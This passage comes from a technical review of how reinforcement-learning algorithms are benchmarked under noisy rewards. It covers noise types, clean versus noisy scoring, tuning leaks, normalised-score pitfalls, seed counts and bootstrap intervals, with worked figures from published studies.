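Without noise, this subtraction raised robust PPO's return on Walker2d from 2,862 to 3,386 over five runs. Liu and colleagues then added random shifts to the training rewards, which could lead to walking backwards being rewarded, and scored the policies on the original reward. At a shift size of 3, the return was −188 with their method and −260 without it. They correctly describe this as smaller degradation, but both returns are below the score of about 2 that random play gets on an earlier version of the task. The method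 removes unimportant differences between rewards, but it cannot detect when the reward favours the wrong direction.

*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses noise with a nonzero mean, adding Gaussian noise with a mean of 1 to every reward. Its new algorithm, CWAC, had smoother TD errors than SAC. But most of the added noise is a constant, which on Hopper doubles the bonus for staying upright. SAC scored higher on Hopper with the noise than without it, so the test partly measures how each algorithm responds to a different task.

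### The methods on each other's noise

Reward estimation learns the average of the noisy rewards, while the distributional critic estimates their most common value. Some types of noise preserve only one of these. The table shows what each method would learn, given unlimited data, about two actions with clean rewards of 1 and 2.

| Noise | Average | Most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 and 2 | about 1 and 2 |
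| Zero replacement, ω = 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 turns into 0, and 1 into 2, at ω = 0.4 | 1.4 and 1.2 | 1 and 2 |
| −1 with probability 0.8, +4 with probability 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

Under zero replacement, averaging keeps the actions in the right order, while taking the most common value makes them look equal. When 2 turns into 0 and 1 into 2, averaging puts the actions in the wrong order, but the most common value is correct. The noise in the last row averages zero, so reward estimation would recover the clean rewards. The distributional critic would subtract 1 from every reward, which on Hopper would cancel the bonus for staying upright. Surrogate rewards with the true matrix would be right in the second and third rows, but only because that matrix already specifies how the noise changes each reward.

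Most of the published tests use noise that, according to this table, suits the method being tested. Romoff and colleagues used three types of noise, all of which keep the average rewards in the right order. Chen and colleagues repeated the Gaussian and uniform tests but left out zero replacement, which should make their own method fail when ω is above 0.5. On CartPole, they tested only up to ω = 0.4, below the 0.5 at which the most common reward becomes wrong, while Wang and colleagues went up to 0.9.

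Chen and colleagues do provide the best direct comparison, because they ran the methods on top of the same PPO code. These are the returns under interval noise (10 intervals, ω = 0.5, 50 runs) and Gaussian noise (σ = 2, 20 runs):

| Task and noise | PPO | Reward estimation | Surrogate, true matrix | DRC | GDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, interval | 948 | 1,166 | 763 | 2,278 | 2,259 |
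| Hopper, interval | 2,188 | 2,104 | 2,632 | 2,687 | 2,664 |
| Walker2d, interval | 1,464 | 1,727 | 884 | 2,238 | 2,170 |
| Reacher, interval | −42.4 | −77.8 | −19.0 | −5.4 | −20.5 |
| HalfCheetah, Gaussian | 2,453 | 2,821 | – | – | 2,832 |
| Hopper, Gaussian | 2,679 | 2,794 | – | – | 2,846 |
| Walker2d, Gaussian | 1,933 | 1,969 | – | – | 2,015 |
| Reacher, Gaussian | −10.3 | −15.2 | – | – | −10.9 |

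GDRC performs far better than PPO and reward estimation on the noise it was designed for, but only slightly better under Gaussian noise. By the paper's 95% rule, GDRC wins or ties in 10 of the 12 tests with Gaussian or uniform noise, and reward estimation does so in 7. Applying the same rule to plain PPO also gives 7, so the noise in these tests was often too mild to need a remedy.

That mildness also helps explain why reward estimation scored about the same as plain PPO here, after large gains in its original tests. The Gaussian noise in those tests was probably much larger relative to the rewards the agent learned from, so reward estimation had more noise to remove. On Reacher, reward estimation did worse than PPO at all three Gaussian noise levels, and at σ = 1 its standard error was 6.1, compared with 0.3 for PPO. A few very bad runs would produce both the worse scores and the large standard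 error. In the original experiments, some runs also diverged when the predictor started badly.

The weak results for surrogate rewards are more surprising, since the method received the true matrix and its rewards should be right on average. On HalfCheetah it scored below PPO. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the correction uses only the observed reward, so it can't use similar steps to reduce the noise, and because they left its scaling setting at 1 on the robot tasks. The width of the intervals probably matters too, because the method replaces every reward in an interval with a single value, which hides small improvements in speed. At ω = 0.1, its HalfCheetah score rose from 1,645 with 6 intervals to 2,196 with 10 and 2,379 with 16, while PPO's stayed between 2,390 and 2,535.

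The two studies' results conflict even on CartPole, where the reward takes only two values and discretizing it loses no precision. At ω = 0.1, surrogate rewards with the true matrix raised DQN's score from 187 to 200 out of 200 in three runs by Wang and colleagues. In 50 runs by Chen and colleagues on the longer version of the task, the same correction lowered the score from 394 to 264 out of 500, with standard errors of 26. The correction multiplies the rewards, which changes the size of every update, so a scale that suited one DQN set-up may have been wrong for the other.

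## Scoring on clean returns

Researchers can record the clean return during training, or they can pause training and run the current policy in a noise-free copy of the task. The two approaches can rank algorithms differently. In both, the researcher sees clean rewards that the agent is not supposed to have, which can affect the result.

### Clean logs and evaluation rollouts

Logging clean returns requires a copy of each reward from before the noise is added, and not all code keeps one. The wrapper in AutoML's *Source code for dacbench.wrappers.reward_noise_wrapper* adds the noise directly to the reward variable, so only a monitor placed inside the wrapper can record the clean value. NREL's *reward_wrapper module* also replaces the reward but passes on the original under a separate name. This makes logging easy but also gives the learning code access to the clean reward.

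Clean logging takes almost no extra work, but it scores the agent while it is still exploring. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes a task called Deep Sea, where the agent moves down a grid of up to 50 rows and finds treasure only if it goes right on every row. The paper's DQN agent picks a random action on 5% of steps, so it makes a wrong move on about 2.5% of them. Even with a perfect policy, it would reach the treasure in only 0.975⁵⁰, or 28%, of its training episodes on the largest grid.

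In an evaluation rollout with exploration switched off, the same agent would succeed every time. But rollouts take extra computing time. Running ten 1,000-step episodes after every 10,000 training steps doubles the amount of simulation. PPO's policy is itself random, so the researcher also has to decide whether to sample actions as in training or always take the average action.

The average clean return over training shows how much reward the agent gave up while learning, which matters for a robot that learns on the job. The final policy's score matters more if training finishes before the robot goes into use. Noise can affect one and not the other. If an agent improves steadily from 0 to 100 over 2,000 episodes without noise and over 6,000 with it, its averages over a 10,000-episode run are 90 and 70, but its final score is 100 in both cases.

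The choice of score can also change which settings look best. ICLR Blogposts' *bsuite applications* compares DQN agents that reduce their exploration over different fractions of training. Reducing it over the first tenth worked best. But the score covered all of training, and the post acknowledges that slower schedules might have done relatively better in a separate test.

### What goes wrong with noisy returns

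Zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ leaves the average return correct but adds an error of about σ√T to the return of each T-step episode. At σ = 1, the error is about 32 for a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode, or about 1% of a return of 2,621. For a 50-step Reacher episode, it is about 7, which is larger in magnitude than a good policy's return of about −5.

This means that measuring small differences on Reacher takes a lot of episodes. When Chen and colleagues trained without noise, PPO scored −4.9 and reward estimation −5.5. A researcher scoring noisy returns would need about 1,100 episodes per method at σ = 1, and 4,400 at σ = 2, for this gap of 0.6 to be twice its standard error. Scoring on clean returns removes the error from the added noise, leaving only the ordinary variation between episodes.

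Picking the best of several noisy scores biases the result upward. If ten Reacher policies all have a true return of −4.9 and each gets one noisy test episode at σ = 1, the highest of the ten scores averages about +6. No policy can have a true return above zero on Reacher, because every clean reward is a penalty. The bias shrinks with more test episodes, but even with ten per policy, the highest average score would be about −1.5.

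Biased noise makes the average wrong too, so running more episodes doesn't correct it. For example, zero replacement at ω = 0.4 lowers the expected noisy return of any fixed policy by 40%. A degradation curve drawn from noisy returns would therefore fall even for an algorithm that learned the same policy at every noise level.

In other cases the noisy return can rise as behaviour gets worse. Liu and colleagues train simulated robots with a shift that applies only when the clean reward is zero or negative. The shift is a random number with a variance of 0.1 and a mean of up to 3.5, depending on the setting. With a mean of 3, a HalfCheetah that stands still has a clean return of 0 but a noisy return of about 3,000. One of their HalfCheetah agents, trained without the shift, earned a clean return of 1,626 by running.

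Something similar may explain their Walker2d returns of −188 and −260. This robot earns +1 per step for staying upright, so it has to move backward at about 1 metre per second before its clean reward reaches zero and the shift applies. If the robots stayed up for all 1,000 steps with a clean reward slightly below zero on each, their noisy returns would have been around 2,800, high enough to make both look like competent walkers.

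### bsuite

The Behaviour Suite, or bsuite, is a set of small experiments that Osband and colleagues designed to test separate abilities of an agent, such as memory and exploration. Its noise experiment repeats five basic tasks:

- a bandit, where the agent chooses among 11 options with fixed rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1;
- recognising handwritten digits, for a reward of +1 or −1;
- Catch, where the agent moves along the bottom of a small grid to catch a falling block;
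- CartPole;
- MountainCar.

Each task has 20 runs, four at each of σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and each run lasts 10,000 episodes. The score comes from regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy. An agent that does no better than random choice scores 0, and one that behaves optimally throughout scores 1.

These noise levels range from trivial to hopeless. In the bandit, the best option is worth 0.1 more than the next, so the earlier formula gives the number of tries needed to tell them apart:

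| σ | Tries of each option | Total for all 11 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 88 |
| 0.3 | 72 | 792 |
| 1 | 800 | 8,800 |
| 3 | 7,200 | 79,200 |
| 10 | 80,000 | 880,000 |

With 10,000 episodes, even an agent that spreads its tries evenly can reliably identify the best option only up to about σ = 1, and at that noise level it needs most of the run to do so. An agent can still score well without finding the best option. Random choice loses 0.5 per episode on average, so an agent that always takes the option worth 0.9 loses a fifth as much and scores 0.8.

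Because the regret covers all 10,000 episodes, exploration also lowers the score. A DQN agent that knows the best option but chooses at random 5% of the time can score at most 0.95 on the bandit. This limit does not depend on the noise, so the useful comparison is with the same agent's score on the noise-free version of the task.

Osband and colleagues do not say whether they calculate regret in the noise experiment from clean rewards, but they probably do. According to the project's code page, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, the library logs results from "within" each environment, and the usual way to add noise to an existing task is to put a wrapper around it. The log would then record rewards before the wrapper adds noise.

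The difference would matter mainly at the highest noise level. Over 10,000 bandit episodes at σ = 10, the errors add up to about 1,000, while random choice has a total regret of 5,000. Using noisy regret would change the score of a single run by about 0.2 in either direction, and the average of four runs by about 0.1. At σ = 1, the error for a single run would be only 0.02. A score that covers thousands of episodes is much less sensitive to these errors than one based on ten test episodes.

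In the published comparison, DQN did quite well on the noise tasks. An actor-critic agent usually did worse than DQN, except on memory. The agents used default settings, so the results compare particular implementations more than the algorithms in general. Scores from different versions of the code may not be comparable, because one update affects agents' scores, according to the note on it.

### MDP Playground

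The bsuite tasks differ from each other in many ways at once. MDP Playground, by Rajan and colleagues, instead generates small tasks in which the researcher can change one property at a time, such as the reward noise, the delay before a reward arrives, or the share of action sequences that earn a reward. The software chooses the basic rewards and transitions at random when it creates a task and then keeps them fixed, so if the researcher turns on only the reward noise, nothing else about the task's rules is random.

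In a continuous version, the agent moves a point towards a target. The clean reward at each step is how much closer the point gets. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a researcher can check the clean return from the point's starting and final positions, without a reward log. Noise at σ = 1 over 100 steps would add an error of about 10 to the noisy return but would not change this check.

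For some of their experiments, Rajan and colleagues report the area under the curve of episode reward, which measures performance over the whole of training. When they scored agents from bsuite this way, only the DQN agent's score rose in proportion to the share of sequences that earned a reward. They traced this to the DQN agent's settings, which kept its exploration rate fixed while the other agents reduced theirs over time. An evaluation with exploration switched off could easily have missed this difference.

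The tasks run quickly enough to repeat many times. A DQN run of 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop, so 50 runs took about half an hour. MDP Playground also includes wrappers that add some of the same difficulties, one at a time, to Atari games and MuJoCo robots. Rajan and colleagues warn that the small tasks can show only broad trends, and that settings tuned on them can't be used directly on complex tasks.

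### Leaks through tuning and selection

Even if the agent never receives a clean reward, the researcher may use clean scores to choose its settings, when to stop training, or which saved policy to report. The result then depends on information that would be missing if only the noisy reward were available.

Choosing saved policies by clean score favours unstable algorithms. Suppose ten policies saved during one algorithm's run have clean returns with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The best of the ten would score about 2,150. If another algorithm's ten policies have a mean of 1,800 and a standard deviation of 400, its best would score about 2,420. That policy is better, but someone with access only to noisy rewards might not have been able to identify it.

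On HalfCheetah with zero-mean noise, researchers could probably find one of the best policies using noisy scores. At σ = 1, the noise adds an error of only 10 to the average of ten test episodes. On Reacher, the added error is 2.2, which would hide most of the differences between good policies. Under biased noise, the wrong policy could get the best noisy score however many episodes the researcher ran. Selecting policies by their clean returns is therefore a minor advantage on HalfCheetah with zero-mean noise and a larger one on Reacher, and it can decide the result under biased noise.

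Early stopping based on the clean score has a similar effect. Under biased noise, an agent may improve for a while and then get worse as it learns the noisy objective more thoroughly. Stopping at the clean peak hides this decline, and a method that learns slowly may look robust only because it has not yet reached the decline.

Chen and colleagues raise this problem for surrogate rewards. The method multiplies all the corrected rewards by a setting whose best value depends on the task and the amount of noise. They argue that nobody can tune this setting without the true rewards. They used values supplied by Wang and colleagues for CartPole and Pendulum, but had none for the robot tasks. They did no tuning for their own networks and copied the settings of reward estimation.

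Their argument is too strong when the confusion matrix is known. The corrected rewards are then right on average, so their sum, before any rescaling, is an unbiased estimate of the clean return. On CartPole a clean −1 never occurs, so at ω = 0.3 the correction turns an observed +1 into 1.86 and leaves an observed −1 as it is. Each corrected reward then has a standard deviation of 2.86 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 1.3. The standard deviation of the sum over a 200-step episode is about 19, which falls to 1.9 for the average of 100 episodes. That is precise enough to distinguish a setting that scores 150 from one that scores 190. If the matrix is only an estimate, however, an error in it could distort both the training and the tuning.

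Tuning also favors methods with more settings. If a baseline is tuned over three learning rates and a new method combines the same three with six scaling factors, the new method gets 18 attempts. Even if all the settings are equally good and the scores differ only by chance, the best of 18 will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.8 for the best of three.

One alternative is to tune on the noise-free task and then keep the settings fixed. When Osband and colleagues compared methods for training DQN's network, they chose each learning rate on the basic tasks, which are the same as the noise tasks but without the noise. No method then gets a setting tailored to the noise, but every agent's learning rate may be too high for noisy rewards.

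Default settings can also affect the results. ICLR Blogposts found that the bsuite version of DQN did much better than its own version on a subset of the suite, and suggested that the bsuite designers had probably chosen the settings with these tasks in mind. In another test, a standard library's default settings made the agent wait 10,000 steps before it began learning. Many of the easier tasks were over by then, so the agent learned nothing from them, with or without noise.

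In *Using Cumulative Distribution Based Performance Analysis to Benchmark Models*, Jordan, Cohen and Thomas argue that reporting only well-tuned models makes methods look better than they are. They propose showing the distribution of results across settings, along with the result after tuning. For noisy rewards, this would show whether a method works with most settings or only with one chosen with the help of clean scores.

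### A small clean validation set

A compromise is to let every method use a small, fixed number of clean test episodes for tuning. People who train robots often have some way to check the result that is too slow or expensive to use at every step. An engineer might measure a robot's speed by hand in 20 trials, even if the robot's own sensor is unreliable. Banning all clean checks would then make the benchmark stricter than the real problem, and would penalise methods that have one sensitive setting but work well once someone has tuned it.

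The objection is that even a few clean rewards can change the problem. In CartPole with flipped rewards, comparing 100 noisy rewards with their clean values gives the flip rate to within about 0.05, which is enough to tell ω = 0.7 from ω = 0.3. This is impossible from the noisy rewards alone. Estimating the confusion matrix then becomes much easier. A simple method that used those 100 comparisons directly might beat a sophisticated one that used clean scores only for tuning.

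A clean set may also become outdated. If it comes from early training, it covers the states that a poor policy visits, and a better policy may reach states where the errors are different. For example, Everitt and colleagues' house robot could pass every check in the kitchen and only later find that it gets the maximum reward under the shower, where its sensor fails.

The objection is weaker under zero-mean noise, where clean episodes mostly let the researcher run fewer episodes. Under biased noise, a test with a clean set measures how well a method combines clean and noisy data, so a fair baseline should have access to both.

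### When the changed reward is the target

Research on worst-case robustness uses a different standard. In a noise benchmark, the original reward is correct and the changes to it are errors. In worst-case work, any reward function in a set U around the original might be the right one, so the agent maximises its return under the least favourable of them:

max over π of [ min over r′ in U of J(π, r′) ]

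where J(π, r′) is the expected return of policy π under reward function r′. Scoring such a policy only on the original reward would miss the point.

Liu and colleagues use this standard in a gridworld where the agent earns 1 for reaching the opposite corner and loses 0.01 per step. An adversary can change the rewards as long as the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most 5. In each round of training, the adversary takes 20 steps towards a worse reward function, and then the agent improves its policy. The score is the return under the reward function that the adversary finds.

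A small example shows how this can change the ranking. On a 3 × 3 board, the agent can reach the far corner in four moves by following either edge. Both routes have a clean return of about 0.97, so clean scoring treats always taking one route and choosing between them at random as equally good. If we ignore discounting, the adversary can lower each of the four rewards by 2.5 when the agent always takes the same route, for a total loss of 10. When the agent picks a route at random, the adversary has to spread its changes over eight moves and can lower each reward by only about 1.8, so the loss is 7.1 and the random choice is better in the worst case.

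A worst-case score depends on how well the adversary searches for the worst reward function. If the adversary misses it, the reported return is higher than the true worst case, which can make the policy look more robust than it is. Clean returns don't have this problem because the reward function used for scoring is fixed in advance.

The same paper uses other standards for its robot tasks. On Reacher, Liu and colleagues train the agents with the original reward, then move the target and score them on the reward for reaching its new position. On the walking and running tasks, they do the reverse, training on shifted rewards and scoring on the original ones, as in a noise benchmark. With no shift in either training or scoring, their method more than doubled the HalfCheetah return of one robust baseline, from 1,583 to 3,288. They describe these results as showing higher worst-case returns,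 but a policy with a higher return on the original reward could still do worse under some other reward function in the set.

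## Comparing algorithms: scores, baselines and random seeds

To find out which algorithm copes best with noise, a researcher has to combine clean returns from several tasks and noise levels, and work out how much of any difference is luck. The size of the reported gain depends heavily on the formula used. In one set of Atari results from Romoff and colleagues, the average gain is 263% by their formula, while the same improvement is 30 percentage points by another formula.

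### Dividing by a baseline that collapses

Romoff and colleagues report a relative gain. For each task they take the better of their two baselines, the plain algorithm and the version that also learns to predict rewards, and calculate

gain = (J_method − J_baseline) / |J_baseline − J_random|

where J is the return and J_random is the return of random play. The denominator is the baseline's lead over random play. Noise shrinks this lead, so the same improvement becomes a larger percentage as the baseline gets worse.

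In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first to 21 points wins. At σ = 0.3, reward estimation scored −15.08, the better baseline −20.42 and random play −20.7. The gain is reward estimation's 5.34-point lead over the baseline divided by the baseline's 0.28-point lead over random play, or about 1,900%. The paper gives 1,883%, probably because it used an unrounded score for random play. This is one of the three largest gains in the paper, although the agent still typically loses by about 21 to 6. If random play had averaged −20.6 instead, the gain would have been almost 3,000%.

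In Breakout at σ = 0.4, reward estimation scored 209.68, the better baseline 10.93 and random play 1.7. The gain is (209.68 − 10.93)/(10.93 − 1.7), or 2,153%. This improvement is large, since the agent recovered 83% of plain A2C's noise-free lead over random play. In the Pong example it recovered 18%, although the reported gain was similar.

The formula can also report a large gain when neither method has worked. In Pong at σ = 0.4, reward estimation scored −20.34 and the better baseline −20.43. Both scores are barely above random play, but the reported gain is 32%. At σ = 0.2, where the baseline still scored about 10 points above random play, a larger difference of 0.16 in the baseline's favour counts as a loss of only 2%.

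If the baseline scores below random play, a worse baseline can reduce the gain, because the denominator is the distance between those two scores. When 40% of HalfCheetah's rewards were random draws from [−1, 1], reward estimation scored 368, the better baseline −305 and random play −272, for a gain of 2,044%. Plain PPO scored −432, and the gain measured against it alone would have been only 500%. The average gain for the four robot tasks is 557% with the HalfCheetah result and 62% without it.

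### A fixed scale

A simple fix is to divide by a number that doesn't depend on the noise:

scaled return = (J(σ) − J_random) / (J_clean − J_random)

Here J_clean is the plain algorithm's return when it trains without noise. Random play scores 0%, and the plain algorithm trained without noise scores 100%. The table shows these scores for the Atari results at σ = 0.2.

| Game | Reported relative gain | Best baseline, scaled | Reward estimation, scaled |
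|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,351% | 5% | 74% |
| Breakout | 102% | 47% | 95% |
| Qbert | 79% | 50% | 90% |
| Space Invaders | 55% | 57% | 88% |
| Pong | −2% | 34% | 34% |
| Seaquest | −9% | 55% | 50% |
| Average | 263% | 41% | 72% |

BeamRider accounts for 1,351 of the 1,576 percentage points that went into the 263% average. The other five games average 45%. On the fixed scale, BeamRider still has the largest improvement, but it accounts for 38% of the total instead of 86%. Reward estimation still looks good, with an average of 72% compared with 41%.

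The reference score has to be the same for every algorithm, and the choice of reference affects the percentages. In Qbert, the reward-predicting baseline scored 7,332 without noise and plain A2C scored 4,540. Using the baseline's score as the reference instead of A2C's would cut reward estimation's result from 90% to 55%, and the baseline's from 50% to 31%. But both would shrink by the same factor, and the change could not turn a small improvement into a gain of 1,000%.

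Other benchmarks have had the same problem. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, researchers often divide each score by PPO's score on the same game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that a few games largely determined the resulting average, and recommends scaling by fixed estimates of each game's lowest and highest possible scores.

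### Returns, fractions and areas

Raw clean returns are enough for comparing algorithms on one task at one noise level. They don't average well across tasks, because a BeamRider score of 1,685 would far outweigh a Pong score of −10. They are still worth publishing in full, since readers can calculate every other score from them.

Some researchers instead report an algorithm's return under noise as a fraction of its noise-free return, J(σ)/J(0). This ratio measures sensitivity to noise, which is useful for studying why an algorithm fails, but it can favour an algorithm that performs poorly even without noise. In Qbert at σ = 0.1, the return was 95% of the noise-free return for reward estimation and 66% for the reward-predicting baseline, but the baseline still scored higher, with 4,868 against 4,389.

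A weaker algorithm can even keep the larger fraction at every noise level. In this invented example, A always has the higher return:

| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of A | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 700 | 600 |
| Return of B | 500 | 490 | 480 | 470 | 460 |
| Fraction A keeps | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Fraction B keeps | 100% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% |

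A is the best choice for this task at any noise level. The fraction of return kept is also misleading when returns are negative. On Reacher, the return for reward estimation fell from −7.07 without noise to −25.68 at σ = 0.4, but by this formula it kept 363% of its return.

The area under the degradation curve combines all the noise levels in one number, the average return over the range of σ, which is 800 for A and 480 for B. Dividing by the noise-free return gives 0.80 for A and 0.96 for B, so the normalised area has the same flaw as the fraction.

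This reversal has happened in practice, though with noise in the observations instead of the reward. Rodić (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, compared four versions of PPO on CartPole. A version with a memory had the highest normalised area in the results, although Rodić names a different winner in the conclusion. Yet plain PPO's return, averaged over the whole curve, was about 99 points higher than that version's. Without noise, the version with a memory scored 229 points lower than plain PPO, and it was still behind at σ = 0.3. It was ahead only at σ = 0.4 and 0.5, by 121 and 132 points.

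Even the unnormalised area depends on where the curve stops. If the version with a memory had kept its lead of 132 points up to σ = 1, it would have had the larger area. Researchers therefore need to fix the range before seeing the results and show the curves as well.

### Wins, ties and the probability of improvement

Chen and colleagues count wins and ties under their 95% rule. One extreme result can't dominate a count, but a narrow win counts as much as a huge one. The count also doesn't account for uncertainty. On HalfCheetah at σ = 1.5, reward estimation scored 2,881, GDRC 2,744 and plain PPO 2,660. By the 95% rule, GDRC ties and PPO loses, although the standard errors are between 186 and 256. With this much uncertainty, the scores of two equally good algorithms would differ by more than 5% about two thirds of the time.

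The result also depends on the order of the steps. If the returns are averaged over the three Gaussian noise levels before the rule is applied, PPO ties on HalfCheetah and wins or ties on the other three robot tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. For reward estimation and PPO in the HalfCheetah example, it is about 56% if the scores are roughly Gaussian. Reporting this probability makes it harder to mistake a small lead for a reliable one. On Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. Like a count of wins, this score doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

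### How many seeds a comparison needs

The same HalfCheetah comparison shows how expensive a reliable answer can be. Over 20 seeds each, reward estimation scored 2,881.3 ± 185.7 and PPO 2,659.7 ± 255.8, where the second number is the standard error. The standard error of the difference is

√(186² + 256²) = 316

The gap of 222 is therefore only 0.7 standard errors, and two equally good algorithms would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of seeds, so each algorithm would need about 20 × (2/0.7)² ≈ 160 seeds for this gap to reach two standard errors.

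Even 160 seeds would leave the outcome close to a coin toss. If the true gap is 222, the measured gap will be smaller than that in half of all experiments, and so will fall short of two standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each algorithm needs about

n = 7.85 (s₁² + s₂²) / Δ²

seeds, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across seeds. Here they are about 830 and 1,144, so n is about 320. Chen and colleagues report 26 minutes per run for PPO and 30 for reward estimation, which makes about 12 days on one processor for a single comparison on one task at one noise level.

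*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training models with reinforcement learning, reaches similar conclusions. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes 99.

On HalfCheetah, PPO was ahead of reward estimation by 184 at σ = 1 and behind by 368 at σ = 2. Averaged over all three noise levels, reward estimation led by 135 with a standard error of 181, so pooling the levels doesn't settle the comparison either.

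Claims that noise does no harm need just as much data. PPO's HalfCheetah score fell from 3,097 at σ = 1 to 2,453 at σ = 2. The 95% interval for this drop runs from about −8 to 1,296, so the data are consistent with anything from no drop to a loss of about 40%. A statistically insignificant drop is evidence of robustness only if the interval around it is narrow.

#### Noise changes the spread between runs

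A seed count that is large enough without noise may be much too small with it. On Pendulum, the standard deviation of DDPG's return over 50 seeds rose from about 25 at ω = 0.3 to 54 at 0.5, 243 at 0.7 and 444 at 0.9. Detecting the same gap in return would take over 300 times as many seeds at ω = 0.9 as at 0.3. A likely reason for the wider spread is that some runs still learn the task under heavy noise while others fail completely.

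The spread can shrink again once almost every run fails. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, one algorithm's return on a simulated task called Sweep Into was 850 with a standard deviation of 934 when 10% of the preference labels were wrong. At 40%, the return was 37 with a standard deviation of 24. The small spread at 40% is not evidence that the algorithm works well, and it would be a poor guide to the number of seeds needed at 10%.

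Researchers usually estimate the spread from a pilot experiment, and a small pilot can give a very poor estimate. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give an example where a comparison needs 17 seeds but an unlucky pilot of 5 runs would suggest 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and then using more seeds than the formula requires.

#### When identical algorithms look different

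With five seeds, chance alone can produce a convincing result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah with the same settings. They split the runs into two groups of five, and a t-test comparing the groups gave p = 0.0016. That p-value is too small to take literally, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most extreme difference has a probability of about 0.008 under a random split. Still, the two groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms.

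Colas and colleagues had a similar result when they compared five runs of DDPG with five more runs of the same code. Welch's t-test, which divides the difference in mean scores by its standard error and allows the two algorithms to have different variances, gave p = 0.031. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two random groups from them. With groups of five, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, and the bootstrap, described below, did so about 10% of the time.

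Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 0.05. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to replace significance tests with the size of the difference and an interval, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how large the effect might be. The interval is more useful for noise benchmarks, which are usually meant to measure how much performance an algorithm loses.

### Bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean

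To calculate a 95% bootstrap interval from 20 runs, a researcher draws 20 scores from them at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and averages them. The researcher repeats this several thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the averages. For the difference between two algorithms, the researcher resamples each algorithm's scores separately and subtracts one average from the other in each repetition.

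The bootstrap assumes that the observed runs represent all possible runs. If one run in ten fails completely, a sample of five will contain no failures 59% of the time, and resampling can't add any. Colas and colleagues therefore advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that it works well with as few as 10 runs per game, but they combined 26 Atari games, for a total of 260 scores. They resampled the runs within each game separately, so that every game kept its share of the total. With only three runs per game, their intervals were too narrow.

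*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how 95% intervals narrow with more seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

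To combine scores across tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement.

The interquartile mean ignores the lowest-scoring runs, which may be the most important ones in a noise benchmark. Suppose every run scores 2,800 without noise, and with noise 15 of 20 runs still score 2,800 while the other five score 0. The mean falls to 2,100, but the interquartile mean stays at 2,800 because it drops all five failures. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which would show that a quarter of the runs had failed.

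### Seeds as the unit of comparison

Extra test episodes can't replace extra seeds. Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return*, measured how much the return of a single trained policy varies from one episode to the next. For SAC on HalfCheetah with reward noise, the median deviation was 207, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 300 if the returns are Gaussian. (They left the noise on during testing, so part of this spread comes from the noise itself.)

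Suppose clean returns have a standard deviation of 300 between episodes and 830 between seeds. With 20 seeds, the standard error of the mean is 197 with one test episode per seed and 186 with 100. Treating those 2,000 episodes as independent results would wrongly give a standard error of about 20, because they come from only 20 training runs.

The points on a degradation curve aren't independent if every noise level uses the same seeds. A simple solution is to calculate the area under the curve for each seed, then find the confidence interval for the mean of those areas.

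#### Paired seeds

Giving both algorithms the same seeds can reduce the number of runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds for every version of its algorithm, subtracts the scores of runs with the same seed, and bootstraps the 50 differences. The variance of one difference is

s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ s₁ s₂

where ρ is the correlation between the two algorithms' scores. In the HalfCheetah example, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of seeds needed for two standard errors from about 160 to 85.

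Pairing runs by seed gains nothing if ρ, the correlation between the paired scores, is zero, and in deep reinforcement learning it may well be close to zero. Once two agents choose different actions, they visit different states, and the same sequence of random numbers no longer has the same effect. Researchers can check this by calculating ρ from their results. Using separate random number generators for the network, the task and the reward noise also helps. Otherwise, a method that draws extra random numbers to set up a reward predictor will get different noise from the baseline, even with the same seed.

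Agarwal and colleagues warn against relying only on a fixed list of seeds. The list might happen to favour one algorithm, and the result should hold for seeds that nobody has tried.

### Many comparisons at once

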